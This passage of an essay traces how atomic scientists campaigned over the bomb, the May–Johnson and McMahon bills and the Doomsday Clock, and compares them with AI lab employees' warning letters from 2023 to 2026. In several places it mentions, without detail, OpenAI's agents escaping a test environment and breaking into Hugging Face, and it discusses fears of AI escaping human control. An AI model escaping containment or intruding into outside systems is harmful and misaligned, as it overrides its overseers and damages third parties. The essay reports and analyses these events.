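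General Groves testified for the bill alongside Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. They told the House that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Gosling records that Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the four members of the wartime Scientific Panel, found the bill acceptable despite some misgivings. As before, the senior scientists sided with the government and most of the opposition came from those below them, this time at Oak Ridge as well as Chicago.

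Opponents of the May–Johnson bill argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy rules would damage science, and that the world needed international control of atomic weapons. Their slogan was "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" Garisto calls it somewhat ambiguous, but it makes sense as a summary of the Franck Report. By that report's reasoning, the bill would have punished American scientists for sharing knowledge that other countries would soon have anyway.

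At Los Alamos, where many people were loyal to Oppenheimer, the scientists argued about the bill for weeks. Willy Higinbotham, a physicist there, wrote to the Chicago group on 16 October that they were discussing it "for all we are worth" but had not reached unanimity. By the end of the month the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week. Scientists also testified before congressional committees. Time magazine described "a parade" of them objecting to the secrecy provisions, and reported that Harold Urey, the Columbia chemist who had discovered heavy hydrogen, wanted a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. Another group attacked the bill in a written manifesto, according to the archive page *The Association of Manhattan District Scientists*.

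In November the site associations formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon changed "Atomic" to "American". It had a small Washington office and one secretary, and it relied on allies for its reach. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists allies including the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. Supporters also set up an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy.

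Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill by the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement that gave control to a civilian commission and encouraged the spread of scientific and technical information. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak, wanted more military involvement, and objected to civilians having custody of the weapons. He also wanted part-time commissioners, because he expected more eminent people to accept part-time posts. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for secrecy in February 1946, but the Senate passed the McMahon bill on 1 June and the House passed its version on 20 July. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August.

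### What the scientists won and what they lost

The scientists got the civilian commission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* says the group was "instrumental" in passing the Act, and independent accounts largely agree. According to *The President and the Bomb*, Congress rejected the May–Johnson bill on the grounds that it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists' movement pressed hardest. Still, some legislators disliked the bill for their own reasons, and Gosling notes that many Americans saw lasting military control as contrary to the country's traditions. The scientists may have supplied organization and expertise for a view that already had support.

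Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist, had gone to Washington in July with George Valley of MIT to lobby for complete civilian control. "The bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been," he said in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. Gosling counts the Act as a victory for civilian authority and says that the House and Senate negotiators removed most of the substantive amendments. Their judgments differ because the Act was a success for the scientists compared with May–Johnson but a disappointment compared with McMahon's first draft.

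The scientists' campaign did not end secrecy. The final Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information on making atomic weapons unless the commission chose to release it. The campaign had begun partly as a protest against ten-year sentences, but the Act allowed the death penalty for passing on such data with intent to injure the United States.

The atomic scientists did not stop the arms race. The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants in 1947 and kept producing bombs, since civilian control changed who ran the weapons program but did not end it. The Bulletin's founders also supported plans for international control, including the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, but none took effect, and the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly.

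In The Atlantic, Hansen credits the scientists with a longer-term success. He points to the later treaties on nuclear testing and proliferation, and argues that the system they fostered helped make Hiroshima and Nagasaki the only uses of nuclear weapons in war. This is hard to test because fear of retaliation could also explain why the weapons haven't been used since. That fear depended on the stockpiles the scientists had wanted to prevent.

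### Why the campaign worked

The scientists had hardly any public standing in July 1945, because the bomb was still secret. By October they were famous for having built it. Farmers' and women's organizations supported them, and senators met with them several times a week. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democratic representative from California, took up their demand for public education, saying that Americans "must know more before their representatives act".

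The scientists also had a bill to fight. Before Hiroshima, the attack was going ahead unless somebody persuaded Truman or Stimson to stop it. That autumn, the scientists needed only to make enough legislators hesitate, because the May–Johnson bill could not become law unless Congress passed it. Hearings gave them a public platform, and McMahon gave them an alternative to support. Their failure over international control suggests how much the bill mattered. The same people had the same prestige, but Congress could not enact international control by itself because the Soviet government would have had to agree.

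In April 1945, Franck warned in a memorandum that secrecy rules would become intolerable if they set scientists' consciences against their oath. After the war, some scientists went back to universities, and those who still worked at the sites argued openly about the bill. The Army could still censor wartime documents, but it could no longer stop physicists from telling senators what they thought of legislation.

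Hansen argues that AI companies' private ownership of scientific ideas, like the Army's secrecy, blocks the free exchange of knowledge and takes decisions away from the public. The parallel holds for secrecy, but the physicists gained their freedom partly because the war ended and the Army lost much of its hold on them. AI researchers can't expect a similar event to end a company's claim on its employees and unpublished methods.

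### The Doomsday Clock

In 1947 the Bulletin's editors asked Martyl Langsdorf, an artist who mostly painted abstract landscapes, to design a proper cover for their growing magazine. She drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, a time she chose partly because it looked good to her. Midnight stands for humanity's destruction by its own technology. The Doomsday Clock has since become much better known than the magazine.

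Rabinowitch himself decided when to move the hands, after talking with scientists and policy experts around the world, and explained his reasons in the Bulletin. After he died in 1973, others at the magazine took over. The Bulletin reorganized its board of directors in 2008, according to its page *Science and Security Board*, and the board of that name now sets the Clock. Its 18 members include specialists in nuclear science, diplomacy and military history, and its chair is the Chicago astrophysicist Daniel Holz. The board meets twice a year and consults a separate Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin announces the Clock's setting in late January.

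The board uses no formula to set the Clock. Members follow statistics such as the number of nuclear weapons and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that they don't feed data into a computer and read off a time. In its answers to common questions, which Transcend reprinted, the Bulletin says the Clock is not a forecast. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, an interviewee from the Bulletin describes asking experts to set aside all nuance and say whether things are getting better or worse, which the interviewee calls "very, very uncomfortable".

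The method makes the Clock easy to understand but hard to compare across decades. The hands stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, and at 17 minutes in 1991, when the Cold War was ending. Both settings were about nuclear weapons. The board began to consider climate change in 2007 and now weighs biological threats and AI as well, so a setting closer to midnight than in 1953 doesn't mean that nuclear war is more likely now. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, prefers to treat the setting as a call to act. In The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026), she called the time remaining "a lifeline, a ladder, a way out" and said midnight would mean there was nothing left to try.

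### How the Bulletin treats AI

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) gives several reasons, listing "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" after the risks of nuclear war, climate change and misused biotechnology. The board does not say how much of the four-second change was due to AI, and its method cannot determine this.

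A longer companion text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), shows which dangers the board had in mind:

- **Nuclear command.** The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that advise on it. The board warned that relying too heavily on systems whose workings nobody can inspect could be dangerous even with a human in charge.
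- **Biology.** AI has improved predictions of how proteins and other molecules behave, and some researchers worry that people will use it to design new pathogens.
- **Information.** AI-made falsehoods, including realistic fake videos, make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.
- **Regulation.** The Trump administration had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety, and the European Union was under pressure to weaken its AI law.

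The companion text does not mention AI systems escaping human control, the danger that worries Geoffrey Hinton and many people at frontier labs. In the board's account, AI mostly makes older dangers worse, and people remain responsible for what happens. The Bulletin says it covers nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies together because it believes that "because humans created them, we can control them". Researchers who fear loss of control doubt that this is true of AI. The text dates from January, six months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. The setting due in January 2027 will be the first to take that episode into account.

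The Bulletin's journalists have questioned AI researchers' warnings as well as reporting them. In May 2023 executives and scientists including Sam Altman and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) covered it in the Bulletin the same day, asking why companies would release and keep improving a technology that caused them such grave fears and suggesting that it might be time to slow down. She also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought the talk of monsters distracted people from data theft, energy use and bias. The response was awkward coming from a magazine that the atomic scientists had founded to publish their own warnings, but Goudarzi's question was fair, because those scientists had started the Bulletin after finishing the bomb and the signatories were still building AI. Her argument that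 language models only predict text without understanding it has become less convincing.

Holz took a warmer view of such warnings in September 2026. 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview he gave in the United States, says he called AI an extremely urgent threat and likened it to the power of the atom as an extraordinary new technology. Asked about researchers who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10%, he was glad that the world could at last discuss such risks. He was speaking for himself, but he chairs the board that sets the Clock.

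Much of the Bulletin's recent coverage concerns AI and nuclear weapons together. In *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported on a July meeting at the Vatican where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders called for an end to the AI and nuclear arms races and warned that the combination was eroding human control over decisions about humanity's survival. In October, Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could help cause a nuclear war by speeding up escalation, worsening leaders' blind spots and flooding them with information during a crisis. The magazine is also expanding its coverage, and in August its editor, John Mecklin, advertised a fellowship in AI and other disruptive technologies (Mecklin 2026, *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*).

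This interest has a precedent in the magazine's early history. In the Nuclear Museum's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*, recorded in 2016, Bronson said that Rabinowitch had worried about the "Pandora's box of modern science", a phrase broad enough to include technologies he never saw.

### A clock for AI

The clearest open imitation of the Bulletin is the AI Safety Clock, which the Swiss business school IMD launched in September 2024. IMD (2024) said it was inspired by the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock. The AI Safety Clock concerns uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, which IMD defines as AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. IMD's team judges how sophisticated AI has become, how far it acts on its own, and how well it can act in the world.

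The team first set its clock at 29 minutes to midnight. IMD (2025) moved it to 20 minutes a year later, citing the use of AI in weapons and the rise of AI agents, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026. *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), an anonymous website that names the same model, stood at eight minutes that February.

IMD's clock and the Bulletin's count down to different events, so IMD's 18 minutes does not mean that AI is less dangerous than the Bulletin's 85 seconds suggests. Midnight on the Bulletin's Clock is the end of civilization, while on IMD's it is the point at which uncontrolled AI could do significant harm, which would presumably come much sooner. IMD also trains managers, whereas Langsdorf drew the original clock for a magazine run by people who had built the weapon they were warning about.

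## AI researchers' warning statements compared with those of 1945

IMD openly copied the Bulletin's clock, but people inside the frontier labs have borrowed much less from the atomic scientists in their own warnings. Between May 2023 and July 2026 they signed four statements that drew wide attention, and in September 2026 Jacob Coxon warned publicly when he left Anthropic. The clearest appeal to the nuclear scientists came with the earliest statement, the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. Since then, journalists and readers have made most of the comparisons.

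### The sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, declared in a 22-word sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed.

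The signers addressed nobody in particular, though the Center timed the release to coincide with a meeting in Sweden between American and European officials on trade and technology, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. They also made no specific request. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had collected more than 1,000 signatures for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but few came from the leading labs. The chief executives of those labs signed the Center's statement, which did not ask for a pause.

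He called the sentence a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The organizers wrote in the introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they also wanted to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would know how many others were worried.

Hendrycks himself drew the link to the physicists in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying that people needed to have "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". Those conversations are a less encouraging precedent than he implied. The Met Lab's first paper on international control dates from 1944, and Franck's committee finished its report only five weeks before the Trinity test. The physicists also had to talk in secret. Hendrycks was in effect asking AI researchers to do better than the physicists,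 in public and with more time.

He also said that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Governments did that mainly through treaties they signed after the arms race had begun. In 1946, atomic scientists supported plans to prevent the race, but those plans failed. That order of events is little comfort to someone who believes that the first failure with advanced AI could be the last.

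The week before, Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed an international AI safety organization modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A Fortune columnist (2023) expected the one-sentence warning to feed a moral panic, and he thought moral panics seldom led to good policy. The signers had not committed themselves to any action. Three years later, Amodei and more than 1,000 lab employees wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down deliberately.

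### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to AI companies. They said the companies held a great deal of private information about the dangers of their systems and had only weak obligations to share it. They argued that with so little government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Whistleblower laws did not help much because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

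They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- **No gagging contracts.** Companies would not forbid criticism over risk, or punish it by withholding money that employees had already earned.
- **An anonymous channel.** Employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
- **Open criticism.** Employees could also speak to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
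- **No retaliation.** Companies would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The signers accepted that, once a proper channel existed, concerns should go through it first.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person then working at a lab who signed by name. They published the statement soon after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, left the company. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had responded to the growing concern by forming a safety committee that included many of its own board members.

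The 2024 letter does not mention the atomic scientists, but it is the AI statement closest to James Franck's April 1945 warning about secrecy and conscience. Wartime security constrained Franck, while contracts and the risk of losing their shares constrained the letter's signers.

By 2026 some employees were criticizing their companies openly. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. It is hard to tell whether the 2024 letter made this easier, because Scholz was commenting on a statement that two of the labs officially supported. Even with that support, almost a quarter of the first signers stayed anonymous.

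### The dispute with the Department of War

HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations. Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk".

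Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that they urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. The signers thought the department was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, in a passage reprinted by the blogger Manton Reece. Hendrycks had also wanted rivals to learn what the others thought, but the February signers needed the information more urgently because the government was negotiating with their employers that week.

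The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers of the open letter from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) lists 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google by 28 February, some publicly anonymous but all confirmed as current employees. The total later reached nearly 900. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, and asked that Google adopt the same limits.

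The companies were divided. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman said, in an apparent reference to Anthropic, that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. Google and OpenAI employees, signing in a personal capacity, then filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its legal fight.

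In April more than 560 Google employees went further and asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* says that more than 20 of them were directors, vice presidents or senior researchers from the DeepMind lab. Google was then reportedly close to a deal that would let the department use its Gemini model in classified operations without the protections Anthropic had insisted on. The signers pointed out that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google's employees might never learn of harmful uses.

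### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, AI lab employees published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon be largely automated, with AI systems designing their successors faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

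The statement had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

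The signers were numerous but made up a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operation. The 70 people who signed Szilard's petition equaled roughly 3.5% of the about 2,000 people their laboratory had employed a year earlier. Both calculations include many employees who were not researchers.

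OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Szilard had no comparable help, and Groves was looking for ways to combat him.

A copy of the signatures and comments posted by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows how little the signers drew on the atomic scientists. Of the 70 people who left a public comment at launch, three used atomic images, and none named Szilard or Franck:

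- **Leo Gao** of OpenAI compared AI that improves AI with a runaway nuclear chain reaction.
- **Will Yager** of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring immense benefit and immense risk.
- **Alex Zhao** of OpenAI compared the race with China to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, he wrote, thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway.

Zhao's history is questionable, since the calculations of 1942 had already ruled that out. All three comments are about the physics or the project, not the scientists who objected. Ullas Gargi of Meta preferred a different precedent, the international treaty that dealt with the ozone hole. The treaty suits the request better than the Manhattan Project, because governments did cooperate on ozone.

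The signers disagreed on many points. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China. People at Oak Ridge and Chicago had similar differences in 1945 but wrote separate petitions, whereas the drafters in 2026 found wording that all the signers could accept.

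Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording too soft. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. He wanted the signers to say that society might need the option to stop. Thezvi largely agreed but thought many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop". Szilard had similarly softened his petition, removing "ruthless annihilation of cities" after colleagues objected, and his total rose from 59 signatures to 70.

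On 4 September 2026, three state legislators, Bores, Gounardes and Didech (2026), called on the AI labs to immediately set up a pacing framework that the labs would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. The legislators did not regard this as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, later accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

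Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the 2024 letter and then worked on the AI scenario *AI 2027*, took more hope from the statement. He had published estimates of which course the world would take on AI, and he made them more optimistic, largely because of the news that day. He stressed that they were only guesses.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a lab builds the base model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Six weeks later he resigned and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing because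 they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

He was more measured in interviews. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, but that he feared a future system that would improve itself faster than people could supervise it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but he expected the pressure to force labs to cut corners. He wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his shares, so it is hard to accuse him of raising alarms to push up the company's value, as some people suspect researchers of doing.

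Several colleagues supported him in public. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying at about 50%. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would destroy his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, replied that he agreed with much of Coxon's thread, writing in a personal capacity according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

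Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July statement, so some of the same people made the request to Washington and expressed the fear of extinction. In July they had kept to wording that their chief executives could sign, a limit that did not apply to the September posts.

None of the posts that Nautilus quotes mentions the 1940s. The magazine itself called this the researchers' Oppenheimer moment, but noted that Oppenheimer opposed using the bomb only after it was dropped on Japan, whereas Szilard, Franck and others objected beforehand. By that account, Coxon is closer to Szilard and Franck than to Oppenheimer.

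### The statements side by side

The table sets the two documents of 1945 beside the five main AI warnings.

| Statement | Secrecy | Addressee | Request | Risk to signers | Employer's attitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Secret | Secretary of war | No unannounced attack on Japan | Publishing would have broken secrecy rules | Compton forwarded it with a critical memo | Government rejected the advice |
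| Szilard petition, July 1945 | Secret | President Truman | No atomic bombs unless Japan refused detailed, published terms | Publishing would have broken secrecy rules | Groves held it back | Truman never saw it |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Public | Nobody named | Treat extinction as a global priority | Little apparent | Three lab chiefs signed | Wide attention, no commitments |
| Right to warn, June 2024 | Public, about private information | AI companies | Four protections for critics | Contracts, loss of shares, retaliation | Signers feared reprisals | More open criticism by 2026, cause unclear |
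| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Public | Heads of Google and OpenAI | Refuse two military uses | Mainly to careers | Some sympathy at Google | OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Public | US government | Help build tools for slowing AI | Little apparent | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | State legislators asked the labs for a framework |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Public | Public and other researchers | Coordination, perhaps a temporary ban on capability gains | Gave up unvested shares | Colleagues agreed openly | Over 125 million views |

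The most obvious difference is that the AI researchers published their statements online, where no official could withhold them. In 1945, Groves was able to keep Szilard's petition from Truman by holding a sealed envelope for a week. But Truman's advisers did not need to be persuaded that the bomb was real, because their government had paid for it, whereas AI researchers must convince people who cannot see what happens inside the labs. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed the July statement wrote that many politicians still suspected talk of AI's capabilities might be marketing. The 2024 signers had tried to address this problem by asking for the right to disclose what they knew.

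The employer's support probably helped "Pacing the Frontier" collect 330 signatures at OpenAI by the day it appeared, compared with 93 by 28 February for the letter asking OpenAI to turn down a government demand. The comparison is rough, because the February letter was still gaining names and opinion may have shifted after the Hugging Face attack. An employer's endorsement can also get a statement heard in Washington. The drawback is that OpenAI helped write the request, which placed no duty on the company. In 1945 the scientists worked for the government and asked it to show restraint.

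The companies have an argument for this arrangement. If a lab that slows down alone hands the lead to a rival, asking labs one at a time to slow down would achieve little, and only a government could bind them all. The February letter supports that view, because its signers asked two competitors to hold firm voluntarily and OpenAI did not. But the argument doesn't justify fighting compulsory audits, because an audit requirement would also bind a company's rivals in the same state.

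Franck and Szilard were writing about a weapon that the Army was about to use, and their failure was clear when it was dropped on 6 August. The people who asked in July 2026 for tools to slow AI later faced no such deadline, so any failure would be less visible. Asking for tools to use later also helped the drafters recruit people who disagreed about whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, but signed because he wanted to have the option. Dawn Song of Meta argued that nobody could safely invent such measures in the middle of a crisis, which is a good reason to begin early. The danger is that a government could agree to develop the tools and never decide when to use them.

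The Franck Report has more in common with "Pacing the Frontier" than the petition does. Both deal mainly with a race that had not yet begun, argue that no country can protect itself alone, and call for an agreement that others can verify by inspection. But the Franck Report tied that long-term aim to an immediate decision about Japan, while "Pacing the Frontier" addressed no immediate decision. It did not ask the labs to change how they tested AI agents, even though OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company.

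### Which letter is closest to Szilard's

One of thezvi's readers said the July statement reminded him of the physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons and turned out not to have much influence. That is a fair description of the petition, but it omits the campaign of 1945–1946, in which scientists helped defeat a bill. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters were useful because they made it politically safer for politicians to act.

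The letters about the Pentagon are closer to what Szilard did. Their signers had helped build a system that already existed and that an official customer wanted to use, and they wrote to the people who would decide. The April letter to Pichai is the most similar in form, because it has one addressee and concerns one pending decision. But its signers wanted Google to refuse all classified work, which is closer to the absolute ban that many people wrongly attribute to Szilard. His petition accepted that America might have to use the bomb if Japan rejected published terms. The February letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", is the closest match because its signers also stopped short of a ban and objected to only two military uses.

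Szilard asked a government to restrain itself, whereas the Google and OpenAI employees asked companies to restrain a government. The employees could do so only because the companies owned the technology and were free to refuse the government, which the Met Lab was not. A government can also play companies off against each other, as OpenAI's deal showed, but the Army had no need to do that with the laboratories it ran.

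### Hansen's three lessons

In July 2023 the political scientist John Mark Hansen argued in The Atlantic that the Chicago scientists had set an example of responsible science that AI developers should follow. He wrote that people who make revolutionary advances have both the expertise and the moral responsibility to help society deal with the dangers. One of his examples was whether to let machines decide to use force, the issue at the center of the Pentagon dispute three years later.

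He drew three lessons from the Met Lab:

1. Nobody can call back scientific knowledge once people have it.
2. Society can still regulate its effects.
3. Civilians should make the major decisions about a new technology, in a transparent democratic process.

Hansen illustrates the first lesson, that knowledge is irreversible, with the Einstein–Szilard letter of 1939, which he calls the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility. The Soviet test of 1949 confirmed the lesson, but it is a less reliable guide to conduct because it can justify building a technology as easily as restraint. The letter itself also urged the president to support the research. According to Coxon, his colleagues at Anthropic justify the race by reasoning that the discovery is coming anyway, so responsible people had better get there first.

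The 1945 precedent gives mixed support to the case for regulation. Hansen writes that the Met Lab scientists "arrived at specific objectives", including a preview of the bomb for Japan, freedom from official secrecy and international institutions to govern the technology. He makes them sound more united than they were. Szilard's petition did not ask for a demonstration, and the scientists polled at Chicago disagreed about what kind of demonstration they wanted. Japan got no preview, the McMahon Act preserved official secrecy, and the arms race went ahead. The physicists achieved most when Congress was considering a specific bill. AI researchers who want regulation might learn more from that than from Szilard's petition. The state audit proposals that OpenAI has opposed are bills of this kind.

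The third lesson is the hardest to apply. Civilians, including Truman, Stimson and Byrnes, decided to bomb Hiroshima, but Congress and the public knew nothing about it. The Franck Report had asked for openness when it proposed seeking the American public's approval first. After the war the scientists put nearly all their effort into winning civilian control, but the civilian commission they got went on making bombs.

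The Pentagon dispute shows why the lesson is hard to apply to AI. An elected administration wanted to use the technology in any lawful way, and Anthropic, a private company, refused. Hansen thinks such choices belong to the public, so on a strict reading of his view, Altman had a point when he warned companies against overriding a government they disliked. But the contracts covered classified work, where the public could not see what its government was doing, and a few people negotiated both Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demands in private. Hansen's principle would require Congress to debate the two uses openly and write the limits into law. The February signers asked only that their employers jointly refuse the Pentagon's demands in the meantime.

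## Rhodes's history of the bomb as reading in AI labs

The signers of the AI letters seldom mentioned the atomic scientists, but some people who work on AI have read a great deal about them, much of it in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which came out in 1986 and won a Pulitzer Prize. In about 900 pages, Rhodes follows nuclear physics from the early twentieth century to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he explains the experiments in enough detail for a reader to see why each result mattered.

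Rhodes describes the factories that took most of the Manhattan Project's money, but he tells the story mainly through the physicists. Szilard has a large part. Rhodes opens the book with him on a London street and returns to him as he tries to keep fission results out of the journals, helps bring the bomb to Roosevelt's attention and argues with Byrnes. Someone in a research lab can read this as a story about researchers who see a danger first and spend years trying to make officials listen.

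### Who has read it

In August 2026 The Information reported that the book had become essential reading at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts it among his favorites and identifies with Szilard. The company's employee book club ordered 100 copies, and in late 2025 Rhodes traveled to San Francisco to speak to its members. The Atlantic and Wired had already reported on the book's following among AI researchers in 2023.

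The most detailed evidence concerns one company, Anthropic. A hundred copies is a large order for a book club, but it doesn't show how many other employees know the book, or whether people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta read it as closely.

Writers on AI have left a clearer record of what they took from the bomb's history, whether they learned it from Rhodes or elsewhere.

### Whether Szilard succeeded

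People who worry about AI have reason to study Szilard because he seems to have done what they hope to do: foresee a dangerous technology years in advance and act to reduce the danger. Katja Grace examined whether this story is true in a 72-page study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes the study and warns that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions.

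Grace found that Szilard's predictions were good. He foresaw that a chain reaction would work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times stronger than any then in existence, and that such a weapon might matter a great deal in the war with Germany. His attempts to influence events had mixed results. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, though it is unclear why. Patents usually make inventions more public, and Grace pressed the historian Alex Wellerstein on this point in April 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. She concluded that Szilard may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and that the patent did neither.

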